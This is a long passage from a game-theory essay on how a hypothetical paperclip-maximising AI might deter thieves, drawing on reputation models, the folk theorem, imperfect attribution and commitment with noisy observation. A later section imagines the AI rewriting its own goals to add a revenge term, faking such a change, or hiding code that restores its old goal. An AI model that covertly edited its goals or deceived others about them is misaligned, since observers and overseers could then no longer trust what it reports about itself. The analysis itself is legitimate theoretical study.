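Later paperclips add as much to a paperclip maximiser's score as earlier ones, but it may still discount future losses because thieves might stop coming. If there is a one-in-ten chance each period that the threat of theft ends for good, a loss next period counts for only 0.9 of the same loss now. Growth has a similar effect, because wire held today can become machines that make more paperclips tomorrow. If the AI's resources grow by 10% per period, that alone gives a discount factor of about 0.91, and the two effects together give about 0.82. That is still above 0.75, but it wouldn't take much faster growth, or a much higher chance of the threat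 ending, to bring it below.

The calculation also assumes that punishment stops every later theft. Suppose instead that in a tenth of later periods a thief steals regardless, and the AI must punish it to keep deterring the others. The AI then loses an average of 400 per later period instead of 1,000, so punishing saves only 600 per period and is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.83. If such thefts happen in a quarter of later periods, the AI loses 1,000 per period on average whether or not it punishes. The initial punishment would then never be worthwhile, however patient the AI was.

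The AI must also be able to respond to the thief after the theft. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) describes a lasting player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If the opponent moves first, the lasting player can punish cheating at once, and this can keep opponents honest. If both move at the same time, or the opponent moves second, the opponent will cheat every time, because the lasting player cannot punish that opponent afterwards. A thief that takes the wire and vanishes is like an opponent who moves second, so the AI's patience will not deter it.

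### What repetition leaves open

Deterrence can fail even when the 0.75 condition is met. Suppose that thieves always steal, whatever the AI has done before. Then punishing a thief prevents no later thefts, so the AI does best never to punish. And if the AI never punishes, thieves do best to steal. Each strategy is a best response to the other, so "never punish, always steal" is also an equilibrium at any discount factor.

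Milgrom and Roberts show that a chain store facing an endless series of competitors has both kinds of equilibrium, and many others in between. For example, if the paperclip AI's discount factor is 0.9, it could punish thefts only in even-numbered periods. Thieves would then take wire only in odd-numbered periods. If the AI didn't punish a theft in an even-numbered period, it would lose its protection in all later even-numbered periods. The present value of that loss would be about 4,300, more than the 3,000 it would save by not punishing.

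This variety is typical of repeated games. As Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the folk theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it leaves each player better off than the worst the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that this always holds for two players who discount the future, but needs an extra condition when there are more. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin extended it to games in which some players appear only once, where the possible outcomes are more restricted because those players always do what is best for them at the time.

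Deterrence is therefore possible in repeated dealings, but the theory does not predict that it will occur. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that the usual equilibrium concept has no effective predictive power in the endless version of their model. The outcome depends on what the AI and the thieves expect of each other, and patience does not determine those expectations. An AI would prefer thieves to expect punishment, and might announce that it will punish them. But the announcement would work only if thieves believed it, and they could equally well ignore it.

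An observer would also struggle to tell from behaviour which equilibrium the agents are in. If deterrence works perfectly, nobody steals and the AI never has to punish anyone. The same would happen if thieves had no use for the wire.

### Two neighbours who can both steal

If the same two agents keep meeting, each can be both victim and thief. Suppose two AIs store their wire side by side, and in each period each AI either raids the other's wire or leaves it alone. Each gets 3 if neither raids and 1 if both do. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in any single period each AI does better by raiding, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither raids than if both do.

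One way to keep the peace is grim trigger, which means holding back until the other side raids once and then raiding for ever. Thompson's humans follow a similar rule when they leave for good after the AI steals everything. If both neighbours use grim trigger, holding back gives each of them 3 per period, while raiding gives 5 once and 1 per period after that. Holding back is at least as good if

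3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which works out as a discount factor of at least 0.5.

The chain-store argument implies that grim trigger should break down if both sides know the last period. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a solution concept under which it doesn't. Each player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger and must use it throughout the game. With these payoffs, both then follow the rule in any game of at least three periods. However, this requirement prevents players from following the rule until the last period and then dropping it, which is the move that makes grim trigger break down. An AI that reconsidered its choice each period could still make that move.

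Tit for tat, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs above. In the second tournament, players did not know when a match would end, so they couldn't plan around the last round. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 original programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. Successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. But the original set of programs was especially favourable to tit for tat, and several lesser-known programs did well against more varied opponents or when moves sometimes went wrong.

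These results offer only limited support for retaliation by the paperclip AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, raiding a neighbour that is raiding you raises your payoff from 0 to 1, so punishment benefits you immediately. The AI, however, loses 3,000 paperclips by destroying a thief's goods and gains only if later thieves stay away. The tournaments are better evidence about withdrawing cooperation than about harming someone at a loss to oneself.

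### Punishing the wrong agent

So far the AI has always known who took the wire. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study victims of cyberattacks, who often don't know who attacked them. A victim can perceive an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

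Blaming the wrong agent wastes resources and also weakens deterrence. An agent deciding whether to steal compares its chance of being punished if it steals with its chance if it doesn't. Suppose the agent loses 2,500 when punished. If the AI punishes it 60% of the time when it is guilty and never when it is innocent, stealing adds 1,500 to its expected losses, enough to deter a theft that brings in 1,000. If the AI also punishes it 20% of the time when it is innocent, stealing adds only 1,000, so the thief breaks even on average.

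When a victim may blame the wrong thief, each thief's behavior also affects the others. Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less. The others can then attack with less risk, so they become more aggressive too. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China. Some attackers deliberately direct suspicion at others. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

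In the model, a victim benefits from being able to commit to a policy beforehand, and the best policy may involve retaliating less when the evidence is particularly ambiguous. Punishment based on poor evidence falls on guilty and innocent agents at similar rates, so it gives agents little reason to hold back. The victim should also concentrate on the attackers it can deter most easily, which may not be the most aggressive ones. But in the model the victim also benefits directly from hitting the right attacker, so the model doesn't explain why a victim that cares only about preventing later thefts would retaliate at all.

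### Feuds and forgiveness

A mistake can do much more damage if the punished agent retaliates. Suppose both neighbours play tit for tat, and a faulty machine from the first AI takes some of the second's wire. The second raids the first in the next period, the first raids back in the period after that, and they keep alternating because nothing in the rule ends the raids. Each averages 2.5 per period instead of 3. Under grim trigger, the same accident leaves both with 1 per period forever.

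There are several ways to stop this. Generous tit for tat, as *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, forgives a defection 10% of the time and is meant for settings where accidents happen. If both neighbours used it, the faulty machine would set off an average of nine acts of retaliation before one of them let a raid pass. A more forgiving rule would end the feud sooner but leave more deliberate thefts unpunished. Otto Borufsen's program, which came second in the rerun tournament and won 31% of the reruns, usually plays much like tit for tat but has ways of escaping mutual defection and alternating raids. It also checks every 25 moves whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and defects if so.

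A player can also punish for a fixed time and then return to peace. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin use such punishments in their proof, making them just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the neighbours' case, a raider gains 2 and then loses 2 in each period of mutual raiding that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, one period of punishment takes away only 1.8, which is too little to deter a deliberate raid, but two periods take away about 3.4, which is enough. If both sides mistake an accident for a raid, each loses about 3.4 under this two-period rule and 18 under grim trigger.

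Permanent punishment is even less attractive when it uses up the victim's own resources. If the paperclip AI used 3,000 paperclips in every period to punish one thief, it would lose the equivalent of 30,000 paperclips today, at the same discount factor. Even if this prevented a theft in every later period, it would save the equivalent of only 9,000. The AI would not carry out such a threat, so thieves would have no reason to believe it. A single punishment uses 3,000, so it could be worthwhile if thieves took it as a sign of what the AI would do next time.

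## Building a reputation when thieves are unsure what the agent wants

The chain-store argument assumes that every thief knows exactly what the AI wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts, in a companion paper, dropped this assumption and found that a very small doubt can make deterrence work. If thieves think there is even a slight chance that the AI likes punishing them, an AI that dislikes punishing them can gain by acting like one that likes it.

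An agent is a tough type if it prefers punishing a theft to letting it pass. Kreps and Wilson call the other type weak, meaning only that punishing leaves the agent worse off at the time. A paperclip maximiser is weak in this sense, however powerful it is.

### The game and its payoffs

In Kreps and Wilson's game, retold here with thieves instead of competing shops, each thief gets one chance to steal, in a known order, and everyone sees all the earlier thefts and responses. Only the AI knows whether it is tough. The thieves all start with the same small probability, r, that it is, and this probability is the AI's reputation.

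| Outcome | Thief's payoff | Weak AI's payoff | Tough AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief stays away | 0 | a | a |
| It steals and the AI does nothing | b | 0 | −1 |
| It steals and the AI punishes it | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here b is between 0 and 1, so a thief gains from an unpunished theft and loses from a punished one. The AI's payoffs are measured in units of what it loses by punishing one thief, and a is how many units better off a weak AI is when a thief stays away than when it steals unpunished. Kreps and Wilson mainly study the case where a is greater than 1. If the AI loses 1,000 paperclips to each theft and 500 to each punishment, a is 2. With the earlier figure of 3,000 per punishment, a would be a third. The same basic pattern appears when a is less than 1, but it takes more thieves to produce it and the last few rounds are more complicated.

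### How each response changes the thieves' minds

A tough AI punishes every theft, so if the AI ever leaves a theft unpunished, thieves conclude that it is weak. Then r falls to zero for good, and all the remaining thieves steal. If a thief stays away, the others learn nothing and r stays the same.

If the AI punishes a theft, r may rise. By Bayes' rule, the new r is the old r divided by P, the probability that an AI of unknown type would have punished the theft. If a weak AI would certainly have punished it too, P is 1 and thieves' beliefs don't change.

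A thief that faces punishment with probability P gets b − P on average, so it stays away if P is greater than b. A weak AI never punishes the last thief, because nobody is left to deter, so the last thief stays away only if r is greater than b.

Suppose two thieves are left. If r is already above b, a weak AI punishes the first of them for certain, because doing nothing would reveal that it is weak, and the last thief would then steal. If r is below b, always punishing can't be its strategy, because punishment would then leave r unchanged and the last thief would steal anyway. Never punishing can't be its strategy either, because thieves would then take any punishment as proof of toughness, and a weak AI would want to punish.

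The only consistent strategy for a weak AI is to punish some of the time, at the rate where a punishment raises r to exactly b, so P must equal r / b. The first of the two thieves stays away if P is greater than b, which is true when r is greater than b².

Adding a third thief gives a threshold of b³, and so on. With n thieves left, the next one stays away if

r > bⁿ

and a weak AI punishes a theft for certain if r is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Below that level it punishes with probability

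(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) × r / ((1 − r) × bⁿ⁻¹)

An expected-value maximiser chooses at random like this only if both options are equally good, which Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium ensures. After a punishment that a weak AI might not have carried out, the next thief is exactly at its threshold and stays away with probability 1/a. When a is 2, the AI spends 500 paperclips for a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

### Twenty thieves and a 1% doubt

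Suppose b is 0.5, there are twenty thieves, and each starts out 99% sure that the AI is weak. The first thief's threshold is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the threshold doubles with each thief after that. It is still below 1% for the fourteenth thief, when seven are left, but above 1% for the fifteenth. So the first fourteen thieves are deterred, and only the last six may try to steal.

| Thief | Thieves left | Threshold | Reputation | Chance of punishment | What the thief does |
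|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 8 | 0.4% | 1% | 100% | Stays away |
| 14th | 7 | 0.8% | 1% | 64% | Stays away |
| 15th | 6 | 1.6% | 1% | 32% | Steals |
| 16th, if the AI punished the 15th | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50% | Steals half the time |

The fifteenth thief has a 68% chance of going unpunished. If that happens, the remaining five thieves steal as well. If the AI punishes the theft, its reputation rises to 3.1%. Out of 1,000 such AIs, ten would be tough and 990 weak. All ten tough AIs and about 310 of the weak ones would punish the fifteenth thief, so ten of the 320 AIs that punish are tough. A reputation of 3.1% puts the sixteenth thief at its threshold. If the sixteenth thief stays away, the AI's reputation stays at 3.1%, which is too low to deter the seventeenth.

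In this equilibrium, a weak AI loses an average of 6,000 paperclips from thefts and from punishing thieves. In Selten's version, where thieves know what the AI wants, it loses 20,000.

Even a much smaller doubt can be enough. Kreps and Wilson point out that a probability of one in a thousand deters every thief who arrives with more than ten opportunities to steal remaining. They also show that this equilibrium is essentially the only one, provided that thieves never take a punishment as a sign of weakness. This is a stronger prediction than the endless games of the previous section gave, since those had many equilibria. The AI must still be patient, because it won't punish even the first theft if its discount factor is below 1 / (a + 1). When a is 2, this limit is one third, the same as in the endless game with the same payoffs.

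### Why early punishments are worth most

If the first thief stole by mistake, a weak AI would use 500 paperclips to punish it and would deter the next thirteen thieves, saving 13,000 paperclips. Punishing the thirteenth thief would also use 500 paperclips but would deter only the fourteenth, saving 1,000. A reputation for punishing thieves becomes less valuable over time because there are fewer thefts left to prevent.

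The AI almost never has to punish early thefts, because thieves can see how much it would gain from punishing them, so they stay away. Milgrom and Roberts make the same point about shops, which seldom have to carry out a threat that works.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, some punishment occurs early. Competitors can't see each other's alternatives, and some have such poor ones that they enter even when they expect a fight. Competitors also allow for a small chance that the firm never fights, which encourages one of them to test it early. If the firm fights, they can rule that possibility out. The firm fights more readily if it has more markets left to protect, if it is more patient, or if fighting costs it less. Milgrom and Roberts expect the first two effects to hold for reputations in general, because a reputation is worth more to an agent that can use it more often and sooner.

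An AI that punished every theft, even at a loss to itself, would not have to punish many. A thief steals only if it thinks the chance of punishment is b or less, so each punishment multiplies the AI's reputation r by at least 1/b. When b is 0.5, a reputation of 1% rises to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. Nobody steals once it is above 50%, so there can be at most six thefts, however many thieves there are. Milgrom and Roberts calculate similar limits for competitors who lose at least three times as much from a fight as they gain from entering a market unopposed. At most four will enter if the initial chance of toughness is about one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million, and fourteen if it is one in a billion.

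### What thieves must see

Milgrom and Roberts name two conditions for a reputation to develop: people are unsure of one another's options or motives, and they can observe how others behaved in related situations. For a victim of theft, meeting the second condition takes several steps, and deterrence can fail at any of them.

Thieves must first notice a punishment before it can deter them. Baliga and colleagues describe the Stuxnet worm, which made centrifuges malfunction at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage until European researchers discovered the worm. That secrecy suited an attacker that wanted to destroy centrifuges, but it would not help a victim deter thieves.

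Thieves must also know who retaliated. Baliga and colleagues study victims who can't tell which attacker harmed them, but thieves could have the same trouble identifying a victim that retaliates. If any of ten victims might have destroyed the thief's goods, thieves would raise their estimate of each one's toughness only a little, and the victim that used its resources to retaliate would share the benefit with nine others. A victim can avoid this by claiming responsibility. When Israel bombed a building in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, its armed forces announced the strike on Twitter.

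Even thieves that know all this may not infer from one case how the AI will act in another. Milgrom and Roberts restrict their conclusion to markets that competitors might reasonably see as similar. A powerful thief, for example, might learn little from seeing the AI punish a weak one. Thieves can also infer less from a past punishment if the agent can rewrite its own goals.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player can't keep up a reputation for non-credible behaviour forever if others observe its actions only imperfectly. A weak AI could still benefit from such a reputation for a while, which may be enough if the threat of theft is temporary.

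### Where the doubt comes from

The result depends heavily on what thieves think the agent might want. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspect that a theorist could make this kind of analysis produce almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt. Game theory doesn't determine which doubts are reasonable, so anyone applying the model to an AI would need evidence about what other agents believe.

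Milgrom and Roberts list possible reasons for doubt. The firm might be playing a larger game in which fighting makes sense, it might already have committed itself to fight, or it might not be perfectly rational. A firm also consists of many people, who together may not act as if they were maximising one thing. Thieves might have similar doubts about an AI, such as whether its developers had trained it to defend property or whether its goal was as simple as it appeared.

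The AI can deter thieves even when they all know that it is weak, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two competitors, which also works with thieves. Suppose punishing the first thief would use up 200 of the AI's paperclips, and each theft would take 1,000. The first thief knows that the AI is weak. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the second thief knows this too, and a 50% chance that the second thief is unsure and would stay away after seeing a punishment. Punishing the first thief therefore saves 500 paperclips on average, for a net gain of 300. The first thief can work this out, so it stays away. It would stay away even if the second thief did know that the AI is weak, because the AI isn't sure of that.

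Experiments suggest that people readily use punishment to deter, but not quite as the theory predicts. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain-store game for eight periods. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, whether or not the experimenters had included any strong monopolists. Players may have had their own doubts about one another. Jung and colleagues also rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model, so its exact thresholds are probably a poor guide to what real thieves would do.

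### When the thief has a reputation too

So far, only the AI's motives have been hidden. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single opponent that gets many chances to steal and might itself be determined, meaning that it gains from stealing even when punished. An ordinary thief can then imitate a determined one by continuing to steal after being punished, hoping that the AI will give up.

The result is a war of attrition in which the thief keeps stealing and the AI keeps punishing, and at each moment either has a small chance of giving in. If the AI gives in by letting a theft pass, it reveals that it is weak, and the thief steals from then on. A thief who gives in by holding back reveals that he is ordinary and stays away until almost the end.

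Which side has the advantage depends on both reputations. Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which encounters happen continuously. With a at 2 and b at 0.5, the two sides are evenly matched when the chance that the thief is determined equals the square root of the chance that the AI is tough. This happens, for example, when the thief sees a 1% chance that the AI is tough and the AI sees a 10% chance that the thief is determined. If the AI's reputation is still 1% but the thief's is 5%, the AI gets on average half of what it would gain from complete deterrence. If the thief's is 10% or more, a weak AI gains nothing on average from its reputation.

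This is a serious problem for an AI that keeps meeting the same capable rival. It matters much less when each thief appears only once, because such a thief has little reason to endure punishment for the sake of its reputation.

### An AI whose goal others can read

Dilmé and Kolb prove that if r is exactly zero, Kreps and Wilson's result no longer holds and Selten's outcome returns, however many competitors remain. Raising r from zero to one in a thousand can therefore change the outcome completely, while raising it further to one in a hundred deters only a few more thieves.

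If an AI's code proves that it wants only paperclips, and all the thieves know that they have all read it, no thief will mistake the AI for a tough type, so it would gain nothing by imitating one. This is an inference from the model, which was built to explain how firms behave. It also depends on common knowledge, meaning that each thief knows the AI's goal, knows that the others know it, and so on. Publishing the code would therefore damage the AI's reputation more than letting each thief inspect it in private.

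It may be more realistic to assume that thieves have a partial view of the AI's goal, which Dilmé and Kolb's model can represent. After each period, competitors receive public news about the store's type that doesn't depend on how the store behaves. On average, the news gradually exposes a weak store, which makes a reputation less worth building. Deterrence still works if the news is vague enough, but as the news becomes more revealing, the outcome approaches Selten's, in which everyone enters.

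This result gives a rough rule for how much an AI can reveal about itself and still deter thieves. If b is 0.5, the AI is extremely patient and a very long line of thieves is waiting, it can deter all the early thieves, however low its initial reputation, only if the news takes more than 1 + C/L periods, on average, to halve the odds that it is tough. C is again the AI's loss from punishing, and L is its loss from a theft. For an AI that loses 3,000 paperclips by punishing and 1,000 from each theft, the threshold is four periods. If it loses only 500 by punishing, the threshold falls to one and a half periods. When the news arrives faster than this, an AI that starts with a low enough reputation can't deter even the first thief. Greater patience doesn't help, even though a very patient AI would gain enormously from permanent deterrence.

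Transparency doesn't rule out every kind of deterrence. Dilmé and Kolb note that if the game has no last period and the AI is patient enough for punishment to be worthwhile, there is still an equilibrium with full deterrence, however revealing the news is. This kind of deterrence, described in the previous section, depends on what thieves expect and not on doubt about the AI's type, so it is still available to a transparent paperclip maximiser.

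### Deterrence without doubt about payoffs

Trockel thinks reputation can matter even when the game has a known end and competitors know what the store wants. In his version, the store chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the competitor has entered. He considers this equivalent to the original game because the choice takes effect only if the competitor enters.

The change matters because the store loses nothing by planning to fight if the competitor stays out. "Stay out" and "fight" are then best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium alongside the peaceful one. Competitors know the store's payoffs but not which equilibrium it is following, and they can learn this from its past behaviour. If the store has fought before, they can reasonably expect it to fight again without assuming that it enjoys fighting or made a mistake.

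Trockel concedes that only the peaceful equilibrium survives a stricter test, which allows for a small chance that players make mistakes. If a competitor might enter the last town by accident, planning to fight there slightly lowers the store's expected profit and brings no benefit, so the store should plan to share the market instead.

Trockel's model is a better fit for a paperclip AI that carries out its planned response automatically than for one that decides afresh after each theft. An AI that could reconsider its plan after the last theft would drop the punishment, even if it had chosen the plan first.

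### Advertising a punishment

Publicising a punishment can be worth the extra resources. In the first worked example, the AI gave up 3,000 paperclips to retaliate, which cut each observer's chance of stealing from 0.4 to 0.1. If only eight of the twenty observers hear about it, retaliation saves 2,400 paperclips and isn't worthwhile. If the AI spends another 500 to inform all twenty, it gives up 3,500 in total and saves 6,000.

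In *Making an Example* (2020), Cimpeanu and Han simulated punishers who could advertise that they punish. In each generation, every agent in a population of 100 played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Some agents always cooperated and some always defected. Punishers cooperated, but gave up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of anyone who defected against them, then gave up a further amount to announce the punishment. A fourth group, the fearful defectors, cooperated with punishers who had advertised and defected against everyone else.

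Agents tended to copy others who were doing better and occasionally switched strategy at random. Cimpeanu and Han ran each version 500 times for 10,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 1,000. For comparison, they ran the same simulation without advertising or fearful defectors.

Without advertising, punishment increased cooperation only if the target lost more than three times as much as the punisher. When advertising reduced payoffs only slightly, close to half of the agents cooperated even if the punisher lost more than the target, and about 70% cooperated if the target lost more than one and a half times as much as the punisher. Agents were also usually better off overall, because one advertised punishment could make all the fearful defectors cooperate with that punisher for the rest of the generation.

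Advertising didn't help when advertisers lost a lot by doing it and punishment was already highly efficient. When punishers lost a lot by punishing, average payoffs fell sharply even though advertising kept punishers in the population. In some runs where the loss from punishing or advertising was extremely large, the population cycled between cooperation and defection.

Advertising also works only on agents that take it into account, and it makes it harder for punishers to survive among agents that ignore it. Cimpeanu and Han calculate the share of punishers at which punishers and ordinary defectors do equally well in a very large population, when punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. That share is 50% if punishers don't advertise, and 60% if they do and advertising lowers their payoff by 1. Under these payoffs, punishers spread only when their share is above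 this point, so the higher figure is a disadvantage for them, although Cimpeanu and Han read it as a slight advantage.

The agents in these simulations copy successful strategies and don't work out what a punisher will want to do next. The results therefore suggest that publicised retaliation can be a successful strategy against thieves who learn to fear it. They don't show that retaliation would deter thieves who can prove that the punisher has nothing to gain by punishing again.

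## Changing one's own goals to make revenge credible

A paperclip maximiser that builds a reputation for retaliating is imitating an agent that likes to punish thieves. An AI that can rewrite its own program could become such an agent by adding a term to its goal that makes it want to hurt thieves. It could then show the new goal to anyone who might steal.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes changing one's own goals as a way to make a commitment. The AI comes to value retribution even when retribution leaves it worse off, and an opponent who sees this may decide not to attack. Omohundro credits the idea to Carl Shulman.

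### Why an agent that guards its goals might change them

Omohundro expects AIs to protect their goals from nearly every other change. An agent judges a proposed new goal by its present one, so it usually rejects the change. His example is an agent that loves books but lets an arsonist talk it into burning them, which is a disaster by the standard it had when it agreed.

An AI can sometimes serve its original goal better by adding a revenge term to it. In the paperclip version of Selten's story, twenty thieves know that the AI gains nothing by punishing them, so they all steal and it loses 20,000 paperclips. Suppose the AI changes its goal so that leaving a theft unpunished counts as badly as losing 3,500 paperclips. Punishing uses up only 3,000, so the changed AI will punish even the last thief. If all the thieves see this and stay away, the AI never has to punish anyone and keeps the 20,000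 paperclips.

Judged by the AI's old goal, adding the term would be a mistake if too many thieves stole anyway. The AI would lose 4,000 paperclips per theft, 1,000 in stolen wire and 3,000 in punishing the thief. Five punished thefts would lose it as many paperclips as twenty unpunished ones, so the term is worth adding only if it deters at least sixteen of the twenty thieves.

The best plan under the AI's old goal includes replacing that goal, because thieves who can read the AI's goal respond to the goal itself. If the AI kept the old goal and only acted as the new one would require, these thieves would know that it would stop acting that way as soon as a theft had happened.

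A penalty for failing to punish thieves produces the same threat as a bonus for punishing them, but a bonus can also make the AI welcome theft. Suppose the AI had given itself a bonus worth 5,000 paperclips for each thief it punished. A theft followed by a punishment would then leave it 1,000 paperclips ahead by its new goal, so it would have a reason to leave the gate open.

### Promises, threats and the strength of rivals

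A change of goal can make promises credible as well as threats. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, and the AI would gladly give her a reward in exchange for nice treatment. It promises to reward her if she is nice and threatens to punish her if she is mean. Once she has acted, the AI gains nothing by doing either. Alice foresees this, so neither the promise nor the threat affects her. If the AI visibly changed its goal to give heavy weight to keeping its word, she would have reason to believe both.

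For an AI that faces many potential thieves, the threat may use fewer resources than a promised reward, because the AI would have to deliver the reward every time the promise worked but never has to carry out a threat that works.

Changing its goal is worthwhile for the AI only if it expects the change to serve its old goal. This usually requires that the AI can gain from how other agents treat it, and that those agents can see at least part of its goal.

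An AI much stronger than everyone around it does not meet the first of these requirements. It can stop thieves by force, so it does not need a revenge term in its goal. An AI with a few powerful rivals has more reason to alter its goal, and a more intelligent AI might find more alterations worth making.

In the most extreme case, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind is destroyed. If one AI gains resources by giving more weight to goals that influence its rivals, the others must do the same or be destroyed. Each might end up caring very little about its original aim. They could all do better by agreeing to limit such changes, but each would be tempted to cheat.

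Even this competition need not make every AI vengeful. An aggressive agent does well against a passive one, but two aggressive agents waste resources fighting, so a mix of aggressive and passive agents could last. The scenario also depends on the AIs failing to coordinate, which is far from certain.

### What thieves can check

The AI could publish its code, or rewrite the code so that its goal is easier to read. If it wanted to keep the rest of its program private, it could let a trusted program inspect everything and report only the goal. Its behaviour would also give some evidence of its goal, though a revenge term would show only after a theft.

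Thieves have good reason to doubt that the AI has really changed its goal. The AI would serve its old goal even better by only convincing them that it had changed, because it could then let the occasional theft go unpunished. It might also make a real change but hide a program that later restores the old goal. The changed AI would not want the old goal restored, so it might have to spend resources searching its own code for that program.

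A safeguard that seems more harmless could also make the threat of revenge lose its credibility. Suppose the AI added a rule allowing it to drop the revenge term whenever doing so would mean more paperclips. After the last theft, dropping the term would save 3,000 paperclips, so the AI would drop it and leave the thief unpunished. The last thief would know this and steal, and by Selten's argument, so again would each earlier thief, back to the first.

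The ability to change goals also makes an ordinary reputation for punishing less effective. In the endless game with a discount factor of 0.9, an AI that lets a theft pass saves 3,000 paperclips but loses the equivalent of 9,000 to later thieves. If it could deter them again after one more theft by adopting a revenge term, it would lose only 900, plus any paperclips used to make the change. It would therefore let the first theft pass, and thieves who understood this would be less deterred by its record of punishing.

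If everyone knows that AIs can add revenge terms to their goals, thieves may take an AI's unchanged goal as a sign that it doesn't intend to punish them.

### Revenge that serves no purpose

Once the term is in place, the AI will punish even when punishment can't deter anyone. It will punish the last thief, and also a thief who never learned that the term existed. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, an article on revenge and nuclear deterrence, illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine retaliates automatically but can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it.

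A badly written revenge term might also make the AI attack an innocent agent on evidence too weak for an ordinary maximiser to act on. If that agent had its own revenge term, the two could end up in a feud that would serve neither agent's original goal.

Commitments can also conflict in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100, one that can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing because they can't agree.

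### Commitments seen through noise

So far thieves have either seen the revenge term or not, but they may see it slightly unreliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in observing the first player's move removes the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example with payoffs that fit a revenge term well. In each cell below, the AI's payoff is first and the thief's is second.

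| | Thief stays away | Thief steals |
|---|---|---|
| AI adopts the revenge term | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| AI keeps its old goal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Adopting the term lowers the AI's payoff by 1 whatever the thief does, perhaps because proving the change takes resources. The thief gains from stealing only if the AI has kept its old goal. If the thief can see the AI's choice perfectly, the AI adopts the term and gets 5. If the thief can't see it at all, the AI keeps its old goal, the thief steals, and the AI gets 4.

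Now suppose the thief reads the AI's goal correctly 99% of the time. If the thief is certain that the AI has adopted the term, it will dismiss any contrary reading as an error and stay away. But then the AI can save 1 by not adopting the term. The thief can work this out too, so it expects the AI to keep its old goal and steals whatever the reading shows. If neither side randomises, this is the only equilibrium, and the 99% accurate reading doesn't help the AI.

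If the players may randomise, commitment can again deter theft. In one equilibrium, the AI adopts the revenge term 99% of the time. The thief stays away if it reads a revenge term and steals about half the time if it doesn't. The AI's average payoff is 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the reading is at least 75% accurate. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small.

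Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) review the dispute in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning processes they studied led to the outcome without commitment. But in Huck and Müller's laboratory tests, commitment survived when the noise was low. Second players mostly ignored the chance of error and responded to what they saw, and first players took advantage of this.

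*The Fragility of Commitment*, by Morgan and Várdy (2013), shows that in many standard games commitment becomes worthless if the second player must spend even a little money or effort to observe the first player's move. This can be as harmful as noise. A thief that is already sure what it will find has no reason to spend anything on looking. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. An AI that wants its revenge term to deter thieves should therefore make the term very easy to inspect.

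### What doubt about the agent does

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think the results against commitment are themselves fragile, because they require the second player to be completely sure what the first has done before observing it. A real thief would have some doubt about the AI's preferences or rationality, so it would learn something from even an imperfect view of the AI's goal and respond to what it saw. This gives the AI a reason to adopt the term.

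*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies a first player who knows something about itself that the second player doesn't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that this restores the value of commitment, even without randomisation, because different types of first player choose differently. The second player therefore can't predict the choice and pays attention to the signal.

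Doubt doesn't always help, though. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) revisits Kreps and Wilson's reputation game. In its version, a tough agent can bind itself to punish thefts, and it chooses which ones. A weak agent can announce the same plan but isn't bound by it. Opponents have a small chance of seeing the plan incorrectly.

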